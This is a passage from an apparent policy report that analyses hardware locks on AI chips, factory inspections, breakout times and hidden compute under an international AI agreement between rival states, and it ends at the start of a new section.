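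Aarne and Petrie do not think this exchange would work for the guarantee processor. A bloc that supplied the only such processor in the other's machines could hide in it a way to restrict those machines beyond what the agreement allowed. If a foreign enclosure held two processors, one from each side, neither side would have sole control of the decisions made inside it.

A lock built into the accelerator would be hard for the rival to verify. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect it fully without destroying it. A separate guarantee processor can be much simpler. If a factory made it with older technology and larger features, inspectors might be able to examine it directly, although the processor would be slower.

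But Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert accelerators from the production line before workers add the separate guarantee processor. This is harder when the accelerator and the guarantee processor are on the same piece of silicon, because the same masks produce both. The rival thus has to choose between a separate lock, which it can inspect, and an integrated one, which the factory cannot easily omit. If it chose the separate lock, it would need to count every accelerator from the moment of manufacture.

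### Foreign inspectors in the factory

Aarne and Petrie describe how states could oversee the production of guarantee processors and finished devices. Each major bloc would keep at least one representative at every facility, supported by cameras and strict access controls. Some machines could not produce a different design without an inspector's authorisation. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to laboratories at random. Secure packaging would protect the parts in transit between factories.

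The leader would have to get past several of these checks at once to insert a bad batch secretly. Aarne and Petrie think that even imperfect checks would probably make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. Inspectors could also watch each chip receive its attestation key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every state monitoring production publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that others could compare the lists and notice if one state had added or replaced an entry.

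The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces is a precedent for intrusive inspections. Special equipment let the United States check that missiles leaving a Soviet factory complied with it. Harack and colleagues note that development of this equipment began years before the two sides signed. But the inspectors checked which missiles came out and did not search each one for a circuit that might misbehave years later.

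Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to secret designs and methods, and Harack and colleagues expect both the companies and their governments to resist letting a rival watch the chips being made. Another advantage of keeping the lock separate is that a factory making only guarantee processors would be easier to open to inspectors than one making the most advanced accelerators.

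Finally, inspectors would test some finished devices in detail. They would try unusual inputs, attack the enclosure to see whether it responded, and take some chips apart to compare their circuits with the approved design. Aarne and Petrie give 1 in 1,000 as an example sampling rate.

If a batch contains *n* bad devices, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 bad devices, this is about 63%. The table also shows the chance of detection if the tests recognise only one in ten of the bad devices they examine.

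| Bad devices | Chance of catching at least one, if tests recognise every bad device | Chance if tests recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10% | About 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Practically certain | More than 99.9% |

The right-hand column matters because finding a hidden circuit among billions of transistors may be very hard. Harack and colleagues consider it unclear whether inspectors could reconstruct a whole advanced chip by photographing and removing one layer at a time. They also know of no way to prove that two such chips are identical, so finding no hidden circuit in a sample of chips cannot guarantee that the rest have none.

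Even so, sampling, like random inspection of installed chips, works well against cheating on the scale of a large training run. At the speeds in the earlier counting example, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 would take more than nine months. A leader that wanted to finish in a month would need about 100,000 bad chips, which even weak tests would almost certainly detect. A smaller batch could still run a model in secret. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad chips, inspectors would need to test about 3% of production and recognise every bad chip they tested.

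Sampling chips can only show whether the factory followed the approved design. If the design itself is flawed, every chip will match it, so the two states would have to find the flaw before production began.

### When the leader stops hiding

Most of these remedies become much less effective once the leader openly breaks the agreement. It can expel the inspectors, take over the factory and ignore the results of any test. It would soon find a way to run machines in its possession without the foreign representative's authorisation they require. It would also need no more processors from the rival, since it would no longer want to build locked devices.

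Chips that the two states have already built and checked would stay locked even if the leader expelled the inspectors. The public key would still be in the finished circuit, and the rival's enclosure would still surround the accelerator. The leader would have to break these locks, probably one device at a time, and earlier cooperation would have made that harder.

The earlier checks also matter because the leader's best plan would be to hide a flaw while the agreement was in force and use it only on the day the leader broke the agreement. If one secret command could open every lock, the leader could free a million chips within hours, without the years of work in the ion-beam example. But the leader would need the same flaw in most of its chips. Sampling would very probably reveal a flaw that common if it departed from the approved design and the tests could detect it even occasionally. The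 leader's remaining options would be a flaw in the approved design or one that the tests could not detect at all.

Joint or open design is therefore the most important remedy against an open break, even though all the work is done before the break happens. Sampling and factory inspections make it worthwhile by checking that the finished chips match the design. Using two processors from different blocs gives some protection if the design review misses a flaw in one of them. An enclosure built by the rival adds an unknown amount of delay, because the leader could practise on thousands of its own devices.

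None of this would bind a determined maker forever. Thousands of experts might find an unintended flaw that both sides had missed, and a method that worked on one chip might then work on all of them. If the two states had designed and checked the locks well, the rival could reasonably expect that the leader could not unlock its whole stock with one order to a chip company. But the rival could not reliably estimate how many weeks or months the leader would need to unlock the chips. That estimate would matter only if the leader could unlock old chips faster than it could make new ones without locks.

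## New chips made without locks

A lock restrains only the chip that carries it. A leading state that wanted to escape the restriction could leave its locked accelerators alone and order the next batch without locks, and foreign keyholders could not prevent this by withholding their signatures.

The key measure is breakout time, the time from the leader's decision to defect until it has enough unlocked computing power for the forbidden activity. This is the wait for the first unlocked chip plus the time to accumulate enough of them.

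### How fast unlocked capacity builds up

Suppose the leader's total computing capacity doubles every D months, and that its locked stock has capacity L when the first unlocked chip arrives. After another t months, total capacity will be L × 2^(t/D). The locked chips still supply L of that, so the rest is unlocked:

unlocked capacity = L(2^(t/D) − 1)

The formula assumes that production keeps growing at its old pace, that every new chip is unlocked and that old chips stay in service. With a doubling time of 10 months, unlocked capacity reaches 10% of the locked stock after 1.4 months, 50% after 5.8 months and 100% after 10 months.

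Recent growth has been slightly faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. The formula needs the doubling time of the whole stock rather than of sales, but the two are close when growth has been steady for a few years, because recent sales then make up most of the stock. With a nine-month doubling time, chips sold in the last two years would make up 84% of the stock. An older Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, gives a doubling time of seven months.

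| Unlocked capacity, as a share of the locked stock | Doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 1.0 months | 1.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 5.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 9 months | 10 months |

The early rows depend mostly on how many chips the factories are already making when the leader defects, and barely on later growth. If production stayed at that level, the nine-month column would still show 10% after 1.3 months, though parity would take 13 months.

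Openly breaking the agreement would also deprive the leader of a lot of computing power at first, because the rival would stop licensing the locked chips. If the leader's computing power had been doubling every nine months, it would have only 8% of its former capacity a month after the first unlocked chip arrived and 26% after three months. A fallback for approved models would reduce this loss and so make defection less damaging to the leader.

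### How much one forbidden run needs

Parity with the locked stock would matter if the rival feared the leader's total computing power. A single forbidden training run requires much less.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent (the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100), the American stock is roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. With a nine-month doubling time, the United States would add 3.9 million in the first three months, starting at about 38,000 a day. This estimate of new chips is probably low, because Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

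Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements, four of which set strict caps on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how many chips the leader would need to reach each level in about a month, at the chip speeds in the earlier counting example.

| Size of the forbidden run | Chips needed to finish in a month | Share of a 15-million-chip locked stock | Time to accumulate them |
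|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1,000 | 0.007% | Under an hour |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 6 hours |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 0.7% | 2.6 days |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 7% | 26 days |

These times are for a leader that receives all the new chips. If it secretly diverted a tenth of them and kept the rest locked, it would take about 26 days to gather 100,000 unlocked chips. Its locked chips would also keep running, because the rival would have no reason to refuse licences until it noticed the diversion.

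A stricter cap makes a breakout easier, because fewer unlocked chips are needed to exceed it. The states could set the cap at 10^25 to keep AI development slow, but then a quarter of a day's production would be enough for a forbidden run.

The training run also takes time. The leader could wait until it had 100,000 chips and then train for a month, or it could put each chip to work as it arrived. With steady production of 38,000 chips a day, the second approach would at best complete 10^26 operations about 12 days after the first chip arrived, and 10^27 after about 39 days. In practice, adding chips to a training run every day would waste some of their capacity.

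Installation adds more delay. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are delivered and ready for use, and notes that they may take more time to come online. A leader breaking out openly could put some new chips in the racks that held locked ones, if the power and cooling systems were compatible. It would not need an unusually large building to house 100,000 chips. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre reached that capacity in September 2024 and had tripled it by June 2025.

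A rival might fear something larger than one training run, such as a huge number of AI researchers working for months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The leader in the example would have that much unlocked computing power about six weeks after making its first unlocked chip. Building up the equivalent of half its locked stock would take more than five months. The time the leader needs therefore ranges from hours to most of a year, depending on what the rival fears.

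### The wait for the first unlocked chip

For a single training run, most of the breakout time is the wait for the first unlocked chips. The length of that wait depends on where the lock is.

Workers can leave out a separate guarantee processor or sealed enclosure if the accelerator works without it. If a warehouse already holds finished accelerators that haven't been fitted with locks, the first unlocked machine could be ready the same day. Otherwise the factory might need a couple of weeks to change its assembly and testing procedures.

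A firmware lock may be even quicker to remove. If the factory loads the firmware and the foreign public key after packaging, it can load different files into the next chip.

The leader needs new masks to remove a lock from the silicon, but its engineers would not have to redesign the chip. They could replace the rival's key with their own, or connect a few wires so that the security blocks always allow the chip to work. Such changes may affect only a few of the chip's upper layers.

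The rest of the process might take roughly six months if the factory starts with blank wafers. Preparing and checking masks might take a month. Processing the wafers would then take roughly three to four months, because an advanced chip has around 80 patterned layers and each takes a day or more. Packaging and testing might add one or two months. Chipmakers sometimes hold back half-finished wafers so that they can correct a mistake in the upper layers, and a leader that did the same might get its first unlocked chips in about three months.

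| Where the lock sits | What the leader changes | Illustrative wait for the first chip | Breakout time for 100,000 chips | Breakout time for half the locked stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware loaded after packaging | The files | 1 week | About 10 days | 5.5 months |
| Separate processor or enclosure | The final assembly | 2 weeks | About 17 days | 5.8 months |
| Silicon, with half-finished wafers available | Masks for a few upper layers | 3 months | 3.1 months | 8.3 months |
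| Silicon, starting with blank wafers | Masks, followed by a full production cycle | 6 months | 6.1 months | 11.3 months |

The last column measures the locked stock when the first unlocked chip arrives. The waits are estimates, but the main result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Building the lock into the accelerator adds months to the breakout time, while a separate lock adds only weeks. A rival would have to weigh those months against the fact that a separate lock is easier to inspect.

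Breaking into old chips would be worthwhile if it were faster than waiting for new ones. In the earlier ion-beam example, a thousand machines needed almost a year to unlock 100,000 chips, so the leader would do better to order new masks. But it could unlock 10,000 in about five weeks, long before the new chips arrived. The breakout time would therefore depend on the physical strength of the old locks under a cap of 10^25 operations, and on the speed of new production under a cap of 10^26.

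A leading state could avoid most of the wait by preparing while it still appeared to comply. It could design the altered masks years in advance and store them. If it could also run a few thousand wafers through the factory unnoticed, it would have unlocked chips on the day it broke the agreement. The six-month wait helps the rival only if someone is watching the factory during that time.

### Who controls the factories

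The example so far depends on the leader's suppliers making whatever it orders. Many of those suppliers are abroad, and Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten described the supply chain for AI chips in July 2026. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the type that does an accelerator's calculations. It also dominates advanced packaging, where no alternative offers comparable scale or yield. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon.

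Some of this production takes place in the United States. TSMC's factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and a year later it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, though the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then. Intel started making chips with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025 and has packaging lines in New Mexico. Samsung has been building an advanced factory in Taylor, Texas. But TSMC has a near-monopoly on making accelerators, and neither Intel nor Samsung can yet replace it. Micron has its headquarters in the United States but has made its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Asia.

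| What the leader needs | Who could withhold it | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC and Taiwan's government | Production falls to what factories in the United States can make |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished logic chips pile up until American packaging lines can adapt to them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and the states that host their factories and Micron's | Production continues until stored memory runs out |
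| EUV machines | ASML and the Dutch government | Installed machines keep working, but expansion stops and repairs become harder |

The American government could take over the Arizona factories or order them to make unlocked chips. It couldn't do the same in Taiwan, but it might be able to have unlocked chips made there without TSMC noticing. Chip designers regularly send TSMC revised designs, and a changed key in one corner of a large chip would look like an ordinary revision. Foreign control of the factory helps the rival only if someone there compares each new set of masks with the approved design.

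Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also rely on American military protection, and Washington has already used its influence to restrict where ASML sells EUV machines. In a dispute over locks, these governments might refuse to help the leader defect, or they might decide that refusing was too risky. A rival would be unwise to rely on their refusal unless those governments had joined the agreement and had people in the factories.

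China could try to cut off the chip supply by threatening Taiwan, but this would probably hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times the American level.

The effect of a refusal depends on how much production the leader keeps. The next table again uses the 15-million-chip stock. It assumes that production stays constant, because the leader could not expand quickly without foreign machines.

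| Share of former production the leader keeps | Time to make 100,000 chips | Time to make 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| 25% | 11 days | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 53 days | 17 months |

Losing 95% of production would delay a 10^27 training run by well over a year, but a 10^26 run by less than two months. Foreign suppliers have much more power to stop the leader from rebuilding its whole stock of chips than to stop one large training run.

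The United States is becoming less dependent on Taiwan for chips, partly because it has subsidised domestic factories so that it can keep making chips if Taiwan is cut off. Those factories would weaken a promise to keep its chips locked, because they could make new ones without locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that all hardware controls depend on a few companies making the advanced chips, and that this concentration may fade before the locks are ready.

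Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite policy, in which states spread out the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make frontier chips alone. A leader could, for example, agree to leave advanced packaging in a neutral country. This commitment would be more durable than an inspection agreement, since building a replacement industry takes years. It would also expose the leader to blockades, earthquakes and blackmail, and the leader's subsidies are meant to reduce that exposure.

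### When leaving would not be gradual

Aarne and Petrie claim that a chip-making state could leave only gradually. The model supports this if "leaving" means replacing the locked chips. Even if every supplier cooperated and workers could just omit the lock, the leader would need more than nine months to regain its former capacity.

The claim that exit would be gradual is much weaker for a leader that has stockpiled parts. Suppose the locks are on separate guarantee processors, and the leader keeps one month's production of accelerators in a warehouse, supposedly waiting for those processors. At the example's rate, that is over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the accelerators work without the processors, the leader already has enough for a 10^27 run, and its exit would take only as long as installing them.

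Stockpiled components also weaken foreign suppliers' power. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 500,000 stored stacks would be enough for 100,000 H100s after South Korea stopped deliveries. A company could easily explain such a reserve as insurance against shortages. Finished logic chips take up little room. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100's, so 100,000 would fit on some 1,700 wafers, in about 70 carrying boxes.

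The agreement could limit reserves of each part and have inspectors count them. The limits would need to be tightest if the lock is a separate guarantee processor, because an accelerator waiting for one is nearly a finished, unlocked accelerator. One solution is to attach the lock before the memory, so that any stored chip without a lock also lacks memory and is far from usable. If the lock were built into the logic chip, stored chips would already contain the foreign key, so the leader would gain much less by hoarding them.

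A leader with a complete domestic supply chain would be a harder problem. It could replace stored parts as it used them, and no foreign government could cut its production short. If the lock were in the silicon, it would still have to wait for new masks. After that, the accumulation times in the earlier tables would apply in full, and other states would have little more than the production delay in which to react to a 10^26 run.

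### Inspecting factories and capping production

A rival can gain time by learning about unlocked production while the wafers are still in the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, proposals for AI agreements have given less attention to chip production than to controlling chips already in use. Six of the eight proposals they compare would track production, but only three include factory inspections and two include production caps.

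According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could check that a factory makes only authorised designs or no more than an agreed number of chips, and that new chips carry the required mechanisms. States could also watch for new factories being built and restrict the sale of critical machines and materials. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes factory monitoring and equipment restrictions as deployable now, and comprehensive production controls as near-term.

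The 1987 missile treaty is only a limited precedent for inspecting chip factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that inspectors under the treaty could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories, but could not enter the sites or look inside the trucks. This worked because a missile is large, but seventy boxes of wafers would fit in one truck among thousands of boxes of legitimate chips. A chip factory would therefore need inspectors inside, or at least cameras and counters on the machines that every wafer passes through.

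Inspectors could also compare records from different stages of production. The number of accelerators should match the numbers of good logic chips and packages and the amount of memory delivered, after allowing for failures. A leading state trying to hide production would have to falsify all of these records consistently, and some would belong to foreign companies.

The leading state's best way to hide new chips made without locks is to report them as defective. If factories start 1.6 million accelerator chips a month and 75% of them work, reporting a yield of 73% would hide 32,000 good chips a month, or 100,000 in just over three months. Manufacturing yields change often enough that an outsider might not notice a difference of two percentage points. Inspectors would therefore have to see the rejected chips tested and destroyed.

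A more ambitious approach would put locks on the chipmaking machines. Aarne and Petrie suggest such locks for guarantee processors, and states could extend them to accelerator factories. A lithography machine might check a digital fingerprint of each mask and refuse any that the key holders had not signed. No such system exists for this purpose, and the leader could attack these locks as it could those on chips. There are far fewer advanced lithography machines than accelerators, so inspectors could visit every one, but the leader would also have to break only a few locks to resume production.

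Aarne and Petrie also propose registering important machines and checking at random that each is in its declared factory and production line. This would make it harder to move equipment from an inspected factory to a secret one. ASML's delivery records would provide an independent count of the EUV machines, but not of every older tool.

A production cap would reduce the flow of new chips. Aarne and Petrie note that states could cap the total computing power in data centres through supply-chain tracking alone, without flexHEG devices. If the cap made the leader's stock double every 24 months instead of every nine, new chips made without locks would take 3.3 months instead of 1.2 to reach 10% of the locked stock.

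That gain would disappear if the leader left the agreement and ran its factories at full speed. Breakout time depends on how many chips the factories can make, even if they have been making fewer. Advanced factories also produce processors for phones and laptops, and could switch some of those lines to accelerators after changing masks and materials. A cap would reliably slow a breakout only if the states also limited the number of machines or closed some factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that satellite images and electricity use could confirm a closure. The leader would be giving up factories that much of its economy relied on, as well as the freedom to order more AI chips.

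### Secret factories

A leading state that could not cheat in its declared factories might try to build a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier AI chips because the factories are too large and complex to hide, and they expect that to remain true in the coming years. A secret factory would need scarce machines from abroad, very pure materials, a lot of electricity and hundreds of specialists whose absence from their old jobs people might notice. The state would also have to package the chips in secret and have a hidden source of high-bandwidth memory.

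This conclusion depends on how much computing power is dangerous. A factory with older machines could make slower chips, and the leader could use more of them. If ten such chips matched one H100, a month-long run of 10^26 operations would take a million of them, but a run of 10^24 would take only 10,000. As better methods reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities, a small factory with ordinary equipment could become enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden factories do, because even a small chip factory is larger and easier to find than the computing facility it would supply.

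Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, and better distributed training methods could let many small sites train a model together.

For a rival, diversion from declared factories is therefore the more urgent danger. The leader already has the machines, staff and suppliers there, and 100,000 hidden chips would be a small fraction of a month's production. A rival with inspectors at the wafer, packaging and memory stages would have a good chance of noticing a diversion on that scale. Without inspectors, its first evidence might be a data centre full of chips that work without a licence.

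## Computing power the locks never covered

No accelerator in use today has a lock to which a foreign state could hold a key, so the leader's whole stock would be unlocked when an agreement took effect. The rival would want to know what became of each part of it. The leader could also turn to machines the agreement deliberately excluded, such as gaming computers, military systems and data centres in other countries. None of this hardware requires a new factory, so the leader could use it while waiting for new chips without locks.

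### Accelerators that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data to describe how much outsiders know about the existing stock. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 15% of the chips, or 3 million. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should find more.

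If every new chip had a lock and the leader's stock of computing power kept doubling every nine months, the old, unlocked chips would supply 40% of that power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But the old chips would still be there. However many locked chips the leader had added, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example could together finish a forbidden run of 10^27 operations in two days.

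### Machines an agreement might leave out

Consumer GPUs are the largest deliberate gap. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, and are arguably better value. They would still exempt gaming cards, because nobody could realistically recall those already sold and a state that bought enough for a large cluster would attract attention. They suggest asking distributors to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary buyers. They also doubt that enough cards exist for a dangerous stockpile, but according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), researchers still need to estimate how much consumer computing power someone could pool.

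General-purpose processors are much slower than AI chips at the arithmetic that AI needs. The largest volunteer computing project so far, folding@home, used home computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). About 2,400 H100s running at full speed would match that.

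Chips just under the legal threshold are a more practical route, because companies can design chips to fall below it, as Nvidia did with its H800 and H20 accelerators under American export controls. Aarne and Petrie think the United States closed most of the legal gap when it revised its definition in October 2023, since buyers then turned to smuggling. A leader and a rival could revise their threshold too, but the leader would have to agree to each revision. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because slow chips with a lot of memory can still hold a large model.

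Governments are unlikely to let a rival's keys control the computers of their armed forces and intelligence agencies, the machines the rival would worry about most. Exempting 1% of the leader's stock would free 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 run in 19 days. Instead of counting the chips in an exempt building, the states could limit the electricity supplied to it. At about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 5 megawatts would support about 5,000. The limit would have to fall as chips became more efficient, and the rival would need to know that the building had no generator of its own. The rival would also have to accept some doubt about sites it had never heard of. Aarne and Petrie concede that proving a government has no secret data centres would be very difficult.

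If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States, an agreement that covered only the leader's territory would miss more than 5 million of the 20.2 million chips. Chinese owners account for only about 1.1 million of those. Epoch AI notes that the big American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Projects backed by other governments accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies seem to own most of these projects. The leader could rent chips from such companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for most of the computing power they use. But a foreign owner could refuse the leader's business or report it, so rented chips would be more useful for breaking the agreement openly than for secret work.

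Customs records would not reliably show where chips had gone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A rival would therefore want each chip to carry the lock wherever it went, so the states hosting data centres would have to join the agreement.

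### How small a hidden site can be

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data centre to recognise from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so that much cooling on such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

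Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The figure comes from a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. This was a single public study, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were, they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records would not settle whether a hidden site exists, because the state could generate its own power and a 1-megawatt site would use only about as much as a large hospital or a cold store.

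Their main finding is that as a violation requires fewer chips, the first part of an agreement to fail is the search for chips that are already hidden. An agreement also has to keep monitored chips within the rules and stop new chips from escaping. Inspectors do those two jobs chip by chip, so a smaller violation takes more work to guard against but does not defeat the method. Finding hidden chips depends on heat, power, staff and paperwork, all of which shrink with the site, while the number of ordinary buildings that look similar grows. The strictest proposal they compare would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites find reliably.

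### Whether scattered chips can train one model

Small hidden sites are more dangerous if they can work together. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, and the internet is far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for longer. Every site has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps, then sends out the changes to its weights. The system combines the changes from all the sites, and each site continues from the result. In the first experiments, quality fell only slightly.

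*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model across several sites without making them keep pace with each other. A central program updates one of 24 pieces of the model at a time and does not wait for slow or broken sites. Models trained this way, with up to 9 billion weights, performed as well as conventionally trained ones. The method also worked with two types of chip in the same run, so a state could combine old accelerators with newer ones. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly provide.

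Home computers can also do this, on a much smaller scale. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-weight model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Each machine held only part of the model, and the software rerouted work when machines dropped out. The system was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, which some 20 H100s could have done in the same time. At that rate, finishing 10^26 operations in a month would take more than 1.5 million contributors, or somewhat fewer if they all stayed connected.

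Epoch AI doubts that projects of this kind will match the leading companies' computing power before the end of the decade. It thinks the technical problems are solvable, but that the projects may not recruit enough machines. A state that had kept back 100,000 accelerators would not need to recruit machines from others.

Spreading training across many sites wastes computation. Training on eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting the computation by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one site. The table applies the same trend to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

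| Arrangement of the chips | Computation needed, compared with one site | Time to match a 10^26 run | Would satellites find the sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 100,000 | 1 | 29 days | Very probably |
| 10 sites of 10,000 | 1.6 times | 45 days | Probably, unless the state conceals them |
| 100 sites of 1,000 | 2.5 times | 71 days | Probably not |
| 1,000 sites of 100 | 3.8 times | 111 days | No |

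These times may be optimistic, because nobody has published a run of this size over such links. The largest that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* found used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of 10^26. A hundred secret sites would also need many more technicians than a single site, and any of them might reveal the secret. Even so, progress in distributed training favours a state hiding chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical argument in the field, because continued progress could make frontier training physically undetectable within a decade.

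The leader could also link large sites that the agreement exempts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. An agreement that exempts every site below a certain size therefore also needs to limit their combined size.

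### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that takes 100,000 chips one month to train today could be trained in the same time with 10,000 chips in about two years and with 1,000 in just over four. Satellites could probably detect a site with 100,000 chips but would probably miss one with 1,000.

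The states could try to slow this progress by restricting research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so a small secret group would struggle to test them. If restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the fall from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take almost six years instead of two.

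Chips are also becoming more productive at running finished models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit set in H100-equivalents would not capture that difference.

Aarne and Petrie reply that efficiency gains also help those with the most chips, who can train even larger models and use them to defend against whatever smaller groups build. An agreement would then only have to control the most advanced models of the day, and could let older capabilities spread.

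This is a good answer if the hidden chips belong to a terrorist group or a small company, but a much weaker one if they belong to the leader. The leader's main stock would be capped, so it could not keep pushing the frontier ahead of what the hidden chips could do. The rival would have to stay ahead of them with its own chips. It might manage that with 1.1 million chips against a hidden 100,000, but not against a hidden million.

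The reply also fails when a fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself. Suppose a model could help locate another state's missile submarines. It would remain a threat after better models appeared, unless one of them could help the submarines hide.

### Registering, retrofitting and destroying old chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the states could deal with most of the existing stock through five owners. The rest is more scattered, though some of it is in large, visible sites. For example, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has 850 megawatts of active data centres.

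Registration is the least burdensome step. Aarne and Petrie would set the registration threshold low so that the states could later add controls on small clusters if these proved more dangerous than expected. But registration alone doesn't restrict how an owner uses a chip that has no lock.

Retrofitting would take years, even if a design were ready as soon as Scher and Thiergart expect. To retrofit 15 million chips in two years, workshops would have to process about 20,000 a day. Many older chips lack the firmware that some locks require, so they could not use those locks. Aarne and Petrie hope to retrofit only "some fraction" of the stock.

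The states could gather the chips without locks in monitored buildings, where inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or confirm that the machines were off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But they do not examine how two rival states would check on each other. A leading state that expelled the inspectors could turn the power back on.

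Destroyed chips stay out of use even if the leader openly breaks the agreement. With the stock doubling every nine months, destroying every chip more than two years old would reduce the leader's capacity by about 16% and remove many of the chips that are hardest to retrofit. If the leader kept those older chips, it would have 2.4 million unlocked H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 12 days.

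A recall would also have to be almost complete. If it missed 1% of the leader's chips, it would leave as large a gap as the 1% military exemption. If it missed only 0.1%, the 15,000 missed chips would take about six months to complete a 10^26 run. The states would need only one recall if they tracked every new chip from then on. Waiting for the missed chips to wear out would not help much, because few accelerators fail each year.

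### How much can stay uncovered

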